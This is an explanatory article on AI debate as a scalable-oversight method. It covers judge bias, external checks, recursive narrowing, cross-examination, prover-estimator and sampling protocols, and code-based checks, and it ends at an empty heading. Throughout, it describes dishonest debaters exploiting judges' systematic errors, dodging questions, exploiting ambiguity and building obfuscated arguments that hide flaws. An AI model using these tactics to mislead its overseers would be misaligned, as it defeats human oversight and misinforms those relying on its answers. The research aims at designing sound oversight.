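# Anchoring AI Debate in Verifiable Evidence

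## How AI debate works and why the judge is its weak point

AI debate is a proposed way of training and supervising AI systems on questions that their human overseers could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give accurate feedback to AI systems whose work is too long or too technical for people to assess directly.

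Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training on human opinion, has people score or rank a model's outputs and trains the model to earn high scores. This works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues describe increasingly hard kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others but can recognise success, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. In still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so an AI system has to point it out. But that criticism may be mistaken, and so may the reply to it. Debate lets two systems keep objecting to each other until the person has enough information to decide.

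Some researchers also use "debate" to mean several models discussing a problem and then voting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates that practice from debate before a judge.

### The game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
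4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum, which gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies. The designers can't reward both debaters whenever both are honest, because they have no independent definition of honesty to base the reward on. Two debaters with a common interest could also settle on a consistent pair of lies.

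The debaters, called Alice and Bob in the literature, choose what to argue for, unlike a barrister or a student in a debating competition. Neither gets a reward for defending a falsehood as such. But experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer to test whether a debater can win by defending it.

Debate is mainly a training method, so a trained system can give its answer at step 2 and stop there. People do not have to judge every training debate, because a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of them. But that model will also learn any mistakes that people make consistently.

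Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not considered, and Alaska looks better. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt ready to decide after any of these statements, so the judge's confidence is a poor guide to when the debate should stop. Instead, it ends when one debater resigns because it doesn't expect anything else it could say to change the judge's mind.

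This exchange leaves out a lot, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost for abandoning Alaska. All the possible objections and replies form a tree far too large to show anyone, and one debate follows a single path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because strong debaters chose it. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she had every reason to use it. In larger disputes, the path ends at a leaf question, which is small enough to settle directly.

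### Equilibrium and the claim about lying

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each debater, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. It describes how fully trained debaters would play, because each would have found its best reply to the other. A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but a given player's expected payoff is the same in all of them. Game theorists call this payoff the value of the game.

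The holiday question shows why an equilibrium might produce good answers. Suppose the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. If Alice opens with anything but the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one, so she has to open with the best. Two statements are then enough to find the best destination, even though the judge never compares more than two places.

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope that at every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They consider this an empirical claim that could be true in one setting and false in another. Training might also fail to reach an equilibrium. They describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to spot lies, after which one goes back to lying and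 wins for a while.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, distinguish two guarantees that debate can give honest debaters. Under the weaker one, every dishonest strategy has some reply that defeats it, but finding that reply may depend in a complicated way on the details of the strategy. Under the stronger one, honesty is a dominant strategy, so an honest debater can follow the same rules against any opponent and win, or almost certainly win. Li and colleagues prove the stronger guarantee for claims that break down into sub-claims without depending too heavily on any few of them. Their proof, like earlier ones, takes the human's judgement of the final sub-claim as given.

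### What happens when the judge is wrong

The instructions to the judge are the only part of the five steps that concerns truth. The judge's verdict determines the debaters' reward, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) emphasises that the debaters have no motive to be truthful apart from what the judge will reward.

A little notation from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, makes the dependence easier to see. Let H be the judge's decision rule. It takes the question q and the debaters' statements, and returns 1 if Alice wins. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, then Alice can force a win exactly when

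∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is some statement x for which H returns 1 whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternating choices. Irving and colleagues use this to show that debate can in principle solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Their proof depends on choosing, for each problem, a fast judging procedure H under which optimal play gives the right answer. Human judges already have their own H, and optimal play will find whatever wins under it, whether or not it is right.

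Debate goes wrong in a version of the holiday example where no expedited service exists and the passport will arrive too late. The judge is sure that passports always come within days, and no argument will change the judge's mind. Alice's objection now fails, and Bob wins with Bali. After enough verdicts like this, Alice learns to open with Bali as well. This is an equilibrium, because two equally skilled debaters each win about half the time and either would do worse by going back to Alaska. The trained system will therefore recommend a trip that the traveller cannot take, even if both debaters know everything about passports and play perfectly.

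Irving and colleagues raised this worry themselves. They called it belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. Debate can make the problem worse because it follows only one path, so an honest refutation may rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. OpenAI's plain-language account, *AI safety via debate* (2018), also acknowledges that human judges might believe whatever they want to.

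Possible repairs include selecting better judges, teaching people to judge, keeping to the kinds of question that people judge well, and taking a majority vote among several judges. Voting removes errors that vary from person to person, but it does little against systematic errors, which are repeated and widely shared. The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats these errors as a weak point of debate.

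Better debaters will not necessarily make up for a weak judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that strong debaters supply the knowledge and reasoning a judge lacks only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. Below it, they learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses and win with arguments that are convincing but wrong. The threshold is an intuition, and it could vary so much between questions that even a good judge would fall below it on many of them.

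More recent work still starts from this problem. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, observe that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines whether debate can lead judges to the truth despite their prior beliefs. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. One of the argument's key assumptions is good human input, meaning that people's judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. Partly for this reason, Buhl and colleagues restrict their sketch to questions about AI research and leave out value judgements.

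### Giving the judge something to check

Some debates hardly have this problem. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that in a game of Go, or a dispute over the solution to a set of equations, anyone can easily tell who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. A misleading argument is more likely to succeed in a debate about restaurants or immigration policy. In Go, a novice cannot evaluate a champion program's moves but can watch two copies of the program finish the game and count the score, so the result depends on the rules and not on the novice's prior beliefs.

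Debates can use an external check, which is a procedure whose result does not depend on what the judge believes, such as running a program or matching a quotation to its source. The idea appears in Irving and colleagues' discussion of questions that involve too much data to show a person, such as whether an enormous picture of the sky supports a theory about the early universe. The debaters can reveal small parts of the picture, provided they cannot fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues remark that debate is useless without this condition. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin came up heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

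Alice sees the coin land heads and says so, while Bob says tails. Bob can make any supporting claim that Alice can, such as having seen the coin clearly. Every exchange that could follow heads could also follow tails, so a judge who sees only the exchange can't tell which way the coin landed, and Alice gains no advantage from being honest.

The same point holds in Kovařík and Carey's formal model. The debaters see the true state of the world, w, and argue until they finish a transcript, t. The judge then performs one experiment, e, and learns its result, e(w). Alice's payoff is u(t, e(w)) and Bob's is the negative of it, so the payoff rule depends on the world only through e(w). Without the experiment, the payoff depends on t alone, and the debaters face the same game, with the same value, whichever way the coin landed.

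A check can discourage debaters from lying even if nobody runs it. In another game from the 2018 paper, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. Each debater may reveal one pixel during the debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she told the truth.

Judges of most real questions have an advantage over the judge of the hidden coin because they already know things about the world. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* therefore counts a fact as checkable if the judge can either look it up or recognise it as true on seeing it. Only looking a fact up can provide an external check, because recognition depends on the judge's own beliefs, which were the problem in the altered holiday example.

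### Three parts of a verdict

Even a good check seldom settles a whole debate. If Bob backs up his claim about passports with a sentence from the passport office's website, the judge still has three separate matters to consider:

- **Is the evidence genuine?** Software can match the sentence to the web page word for word.
- **What does it imply?** A two-week service gets this traveller to Bali only if the traveller qualifies for it and the flight leaves late enough.
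- **Has the judge seen enough?** A passport that arrives on time does not make Bali the better choice if Bob has kept quiet about the rainy season.

Courts similarly distinguish whether an item is genuine from what it implies. Rule 901 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) covers genuineness. It requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what they claim it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates implication with the example of type A blood found at a crime scene, when the accused and half of the suspect population have that blood type. The probability of finding type A blood there is 1 if the accused is guilty and 0.5 if the accused is innocent, so the match favours guilt by two to one, which is some evidence but not much.

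People can agree on what evidence implies and still disagree about whether it is sufficient. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bus injures someone who cannot tell which company owned it. One company owns 75 per cent of the buses in town, and nobody disputes that figure. On one reading of the civil standard of proof, the court needs only a probability above one half, but most lawyers would call this evidence insufficient.

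External checks differ in how much they leave for the judge to decide. Matching a quotation to its source shows only that the quotation is genuine. Running a program can settle more if the debaters disagree about its output.

### Answer keys and consultancy

An answer key serves a different purpose from an external check. An experiment needs a key, the set of correct answers, so that experimenters can measure whether debate found the truth. Neither the debaters nor the judge see it during the debate. The experiment also needs checkable facts, to give the judge evidence for a decision. A mathematics problem with a known solution provides a key, but it gives the judge an external check only if the rules let someone run the calculation. Outside experiments there is usually no key, and anyone who had one could train a model on it directly.

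*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used both an external check on whether the evidence was genuine and an answer key. Its judges answered questions about short stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters could quote limited excerpts, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were word for word. The answer key came from an existing set of reading-comprehension questions.

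A debater's score was log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, so it depended only on the judge's opinion. The judge's score required the answer key, because it was log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to prolong the debate.

Michael and colleagues also introduced a comparison condition called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer without an opponent. The consultant has an equal chance of having to defend the right answer or the wrong one. The judge questions the consultant and then chooses an answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same baseline for language models. Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which one expert of uncertain honesty addresses a person who cannot tell truth from falsehood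 unaided. It is harsher than the ordinary case because a real model might well be right more than half the time.

The consultant in the 2023 study could also quote the story, and could use twice as much text and quotation per turn as a single debater, to match what two debaters could supply together. Because both conditions gave judges quotations as a check, a difference in their accuracy would point to the effect of having an opponent rather than the effect of having quotations.

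## Narrowing a large dispute to one checkable question

Most claims worth debating are too large to settle with a single check. For example, running a long computer program once shows what it does on one input, and verifying a quotation confirms one sentence of a report. Debaters can still use a check if they divide the claim into parts, set aside the parts they agree on, and keep dividing the part they dispute until they reach a question that a single check can settle.

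### Halving a count of primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a count of prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but cannot count the primes in a whole range.

Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range. There are four primes from 1 to 8 and two from 9 to 16, so correct figures would add up to six, and she must misstate at least one of them. She puts the extra prime in the upper half. Bob, who can count primes, says which half is wrong, and Alice must then divide her figure for that half in the same way.

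| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | neither is prime | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is left defending only the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. The judge has checked four small sums and tested one number. Alice would have done best to open with the true answer, six, because she could then have given correct figures at every step, and any path Bob chose would have ended at a true statement about one number.

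Each round halves the range, so a range of N numbers takes log₂ N rounds. About a million numbers take twenty rounds, and the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ take a hundred. Testing all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take about 10³⁰ primality tests, and the best counting method Irving and colleagues knew of in 2018 would have needed roughly 2⁵⁰ operations, or about 10¹⁵. The judge avoids this work, but the debaters don't, because Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the correct count for each half.

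The same procedure works for a long simulation. Alice states the simulation's state at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same starting point always leads to the same result.

Disputes in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way, though less neatly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large software change. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. Bob disputes one step, which calls a library (a package of ready-made code), saying that the library doesn't behave as Alice claims. Alice cites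 the library's documentation, and Bob replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can now check which version is installed without reading the rest of the code.

### A check that works without being used

In the cat-or-dog game, each debater may reveal only one pixel of a photograph that the judge can't see. One pixel is almost no evidence of whether the animal is a cat, so the debaters have to narrow their dispute to a question that one pixel can help answer. They do this by talking and by drawing rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background.

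In Irving and colleagues' example, the photograph shows a cat. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, can't admit that, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the spot and replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie from Bob has to fit everything around it. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice wins by revealing it.

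The one-pixel limit barely disadvantages an honest debater, because exposing one lie is enough to win. If Alice states the colours of thirty pixels and Bob disputes none of them, the judge can accept all thirty. The judge might never see a pixel if both players are skilled. The threat of exposure works only if both debaters know the true colours.

There is little evidence that this works with people. Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and played it informally. They report that lying is extremely difficult if the players know how to play, but they don't report the number of games or a win rate. They left formal experiments to later work.

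### What DEBATE = PSPACE means

Irving and colleagues express the theoretical power of debate as an equation, DEBATE = PSPACE. DEBATE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast judging procedure can settle correctly when two debaters play optimally and the number of turns grows only polynomially with the size of the question. This class is the same as PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

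The number of turns accounts for much of this power. A fast judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system proposes an answer with evidence, the judge can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn reaches a class that theorists believe is larger, and if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulations that run for exponentially many steps, as long as a description of their current state stays small. Debate of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by trying every possible line of argument one at a time, remembering only the current one.

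The theorem makes strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play without mistakes, and the judge follows the judging procedure without mistakes. Everything in dispute must also fit into statements short enough for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Later researchers had problems with both the length of the statements and the debaters' computing power.

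### Cross-examination

A team at OpenAI tested debate in 2019 with people as debaters and judges, mostly on short physics puzzles. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020) that free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore made the debaters choose one disputed claim in each round and devote the next round to it. Dishonest debaters responded by making ambiguous claims.

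They illustrate this with another count of primes. A dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the claim that there are five up to 10, when there are four. To defend that claim, the dishonest debater says there are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime is 7. The debater can use the first meaning when the opponent attacks the count and the second when the opponent attacks the addition.

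Cross-examination removes this choice by letting the honest debater question a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which objection is coming, so it can't tailor its answer to avoid it. In this example, the copy says that "between" means above 5 and up to 10. The honest debater can then dispute the count, and the judge only has to check that the range contains one prime, 7. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

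In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. Nobody writes out such a proof, but a debater whose separate copies must answer consistently about any part of it has in effect fixed the whole proof in advance. A language model is easy to cross-examine because an operator can run it again with the later part of the debate removed. People can't be copied, so the team approximated the rule, for example by letting debaters go back and replay a round after a surprising answer. Barnes and colleagues say the method looked promising on several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figures.

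### Checking one step of a transcript

Debate with cross-examination still assumes unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for honest debaters. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem alone would take, and the judge does far less. An honest debater can win within these limits even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

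They start from a set of instructions for answering the question, which takes T steps to carry out. At some steps the instructions call for information from an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can query but nobody can inspect. The simplest version assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, and they treat oracles with random answers separately. A transcript is a record of what each step produced, and its last entry is the answer to the question. The debate then has three steps:

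1. Alice writes out the transcript.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and lists the earlier entries which that step uses.
3. The judge reads only those entries, carries out that one step, and compares the result with what Alice wrote. If they match, Alice wins. If they don't, Bob wins.

An honest Alice is safe because every entry in her transcript will pass the check. If her final answer is wrong, at least one entry must not follow from the entries it relies on. Bob finds the error by following the instructions himself, and he has to name the step where it began. If Alice misreports step 5 and then reasons correctly from the false entry, the later steps will pass the check and only step 5 will fail.

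In the holiday debate, Alice's transcript might contain thousands of steps, in which she searches for flights, reads the passport office's website and compares hotels. Bob challenges the step where she recorded a two-week passport service, and the judge opens that one page of the website to check whether it lists that service.

The judge makes a constant number of oracle queries, regardless of T. The debaters' work grows as T log T, only slightly more than the T steps of the computation. The judge's work grows only as l log T, where l is the length of one query, because positions in a longer transcript take more digits to write down. The protocol counts as a form of cross-examination because the judge may go straight to one place in the transcript without reading the rest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without this feature, in which Alice states the situation halfway through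 the computation and Bob chooses a half, as in the prime count.

The debaters also need answers from the oracle. In training, they would rely on their own predictions of what the oracle would say, and only the judge's query would go to a real person or instrument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may overestimate how accurately AI systems can predict human judgement.

### What can serve as the oracle

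The oracle is often a person, because the research aims to make good use of scarce human judgement. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it to include any outside source of information, such as search results, readings from a camera or sensor, or the output of other software, and the mathematics is the same for all of them.

The verdict depends on a thermometer if Bob's challenge ends at a temperature reading, but on a person's opinion if it ends at whether a contract clause is fair. That is true even if the debaters have narrowed a hundred-page contract to that one clause. So narrowing reduces how much the judge has to decide, but it provides an external check only when the last step is something like a measurement or a look-up. The theorem applies equally to both debates and assumes in each that the oracle's answer is correct.

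### Why an oracle calls for an opponent

Without an oracle, a judge might not need two debaters. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted system can convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE by responding to a series of random challenges. This result, IP = PSPACE, relies on a precise mathematical description of the computation. No such description exists for a person's judgement or for what a thermometer will read. When the computation can consult an oracle, IP = PSPACE is false in general, but DEBATE = PSPACE remains true.

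Suppose Alice claims that all 1,000 sensors in a cold store stayed below 5 degrees, but one did not. A judge who checks ten sensors at random has a 1 per cent chance of including that sensor. Bob, her opponent, has checked every reading and can name the sensor, so the judge only has to check that one.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) find two situations where one system is enough. They want an alternative because debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which may not be true. In the first situation, the conclusion is robust, meaning it would still hold if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong. If it can withstand errors in 5 per cent of the answers, a false conclusion requires errors in more than 5 per cent, and the judge can expect to find one within about twenty random checks. In the second, the oracle's answers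 follow a simple algebraic formula (a low-degree polynomial). Chen and colleagues show that a database can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do that for human judgement. The claim about the cold store fits neither case as it stands, because a single warm sensor makes it false.

### Obfuscated arguments

The transcript protocol requires Alice to write out every step in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this may be impossible. An AI system's reasoning can be short because it uses concepts that people lack, while the same reasoning in steps that people can follow is too long to produce. In the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before the debate began. To avoid this, the debaters have to return to dividing the claim during the debate, which works only if Bob can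 tell which part is wrong.

Sometimes Bob knows that Alice's conclusion is false but can't tell which part of her argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests show that the number is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and no published method can find them in a practical amount of time. Suppose Alice says that it is prime. She defends this by choosing some number X and claiming that it has no factor below X and none above X. Bob knows that she is wrong, but if he could identify the false claim each time she divided the range further, he would have factored the number. If he guesses, his chance of still being on the right track halves every round and is below one in a thousand after ten rounds, so dividing the range,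 which exposed Alice's error about the number 15, protects her here.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't reveal it. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever he insists there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so his failure to find one means little. They worry more about arguments that look ordinary. Barnes and her colleagues had already encountered one in a debate about water squirting from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. She was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used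 Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for such arguments. Take a false conclusion F and any statement A that seems about 50 per cent likely to be true. Alice argues for F with two claims:

1. A is true.
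2. If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks a statement A that nobody in the debate knows to be true or false, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. Nobody in the debate knows which, so each claim looks about 50 per cent likely. Alice can then defend each claim in the same way with another uncertain statement, which gives four claims of which exactly one is false, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and any one that Bob picks is almost certainly true.

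Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct a dishonest argument of this kind, which a judge could not tell from an honest one, for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were long and fragile too. In their honest examples, less than half of the argument already contained about 30 claims. Among the claims that were not broken down further, the largest disagreement was over whether a claim was almost certain or 96 per cent likely, yet the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater. The researchers constructed these examples themselves and did not run a controlled experiment, so the examples show that such arguments exist but not how often trained AI debaters would find them.

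Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate between debaters with limited computing power can be trusted only for problems in MA, the class whose answers have a proof short enough for a fast, randomised procedure to check in full. For those problems, the debaters could just as well write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check it. Barnes and Christiano expected a longer argument to be trustworthy only if it was robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong, and they believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

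### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the mistake in the claim made by Alice, the prover. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At the end, the judge's answer to the leaf question shows how far off Bob was. Alice gains in proportion to his error if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one. She also gains if Bob's estimates contradict those he gave in the previous round and she predicted which way they would move.

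Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He can then be certain that the overall claim is false while giving each sub-claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only 0.1. If she splits that sub-claim into ten more in the same way, his figure is off by only 0.01, and she therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

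The same method can defeat an honest Alice. If all ten of her sub-claims are true, Bob can still say that exactly one is false, and she again gains only 0.1 by correcting him. The protocol can't tell these two cases apart, so it rejects both. For Alice to win reliably when she is right, her argument must be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this with a number ρ (the Greek letter rho). Suppose someone changes the answers to the sub-claims at random, so that each answer has a probability of at most ε of being changed. The argument is ρ-stable if

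probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for every way of doing this. A low ρ means that small errors in the parts make little difference to the whole. When all ten sub-claims have to be true, changing one at random gives each a probability of 0.1 of changing, and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether most studies find that a drug works. Suppose there are 90 studies and 60 find that the drug works. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If someone overturns 15 of the 60 at random, each has a probability of 15/60, or 0.25, of changing, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 9,000 studies in the same proportions.

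The protocol needs stability only so that honest arguments can win. Bob can defeat a false claim on average even if Alice's argument is unstable, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims. An honest Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim in her breakdown correctly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. She needs to find only one breakdown that is both stable and provable, and training would reward her for looking for it.

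The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a particular wrong answer may still win. It also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply to it. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists who requires not too much more computing power than Alice, but the procedure it uses to construct him requires the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Whether ordinary training would find such a Bob is an open question. The bound on the computing power he requires also grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step, so ten sub-claims give a factor of about a billion.

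The reward for honesty can also be small. An honest Alice can count on an average payoff of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of rounds of division. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/256. Developers could still use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training had succeeded. The July 2026 version of the theory corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability in a way that did not support the proof.

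### Sampling where the flaw might be

Li and colleagues have since published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from that calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until the judge settles a leaf question.

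Mathematicians call this measure of sensitivity fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to ρ. In Li and colleagues' example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because two-thirds of the published papers support it. If most papers do not support it, Alice must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts in favour, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by checking one of those at random. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority. Here ρ is 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding an error. He can instead object that the argument is too delicate, and win without checking any papers.

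Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because Bob needs to understand only how the parts of her argument fit together, not where the flaw is. If her argument passes the sensitivity test, any set of errors large enough to make the conclusion wrong is large enough for random sampling to find.

One debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds of division, so the judge has to see several debates. If an argument is divided into 99 sub-claims at each step for three rounds, checking every final sub-claim would mean settling 970,299 questions. With ρ = 4, a single debate catches a false claim at least 1 time in 64, and about 190 debates catch it with 95 per cent probability. The judge settles one question per debate, or about 190 in total.

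This protocol's guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. The protocol still needs an honest Alice who can find a stable breakdown and answer every part of it. The debaters and the judge must also agree in advance on a simple rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote, and people must be able to tell whether a breakdown is valid.

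Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query the oracle without looking inside it. If every way of breaking down a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each step, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. They call their protocol instance-optimal because of this result, which assumes that all the leaf questions are different. The result also means that debate has no shortcut when every part of an argument must be true, because ρ then equals the number of parts and the judge may have to check them all.

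Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to support any mathematical sub-claim with a proof written for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically. Debaters would use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

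## Running code and checking formal proofs

Running a program can settle a debate about whether it works. A program is correct only if it gives the right output on every permitted input, so one wrong output proves it incorrect. Passing tests can't rule out an error on an untested input.

In the programming-contest problem "Construct a tree", a program receives two numbers, n and s, and has to build a tree of n nodes, with node 1 at the top and every other node attached to a parent. A node's subtree is that node plus everything below it, and the sizes of all n subtrees must add up to s. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No". If several exist, it should choose one where the largest number of children any node has is as small as possible.

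*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, includes an AI-written program that should build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given target. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the top node's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The program rejects targets below n but wrongly accepts those from n to 2n − 2. Suppose Bob runs it with five nodes and a target of 7. It should print "No", because the smallest possible total is 9, but it prints "Yes" and attaches four nodes directly to node 1. The subtree sizes are 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 9. The judge can check that sum without understanding the program, and Alice can't rebut it.

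The same program passes all three examples in the problem statement, but it has a second fault. With three nodes and a target of 6, the only solution is a single chain, but the program makes node 3 its own parent. The problem permits about 10¹⁵ combinations of node count and target, too many to test them all.

An opponent is useful here because finding a failing input takes skill, while checking one takes almost none. A single failing input also takes the dispute straight to a leaf question, so Bob doesn't have to narrow it by halves. If Bob can't find a failing input, the code may still have one.

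### When the test is wrong

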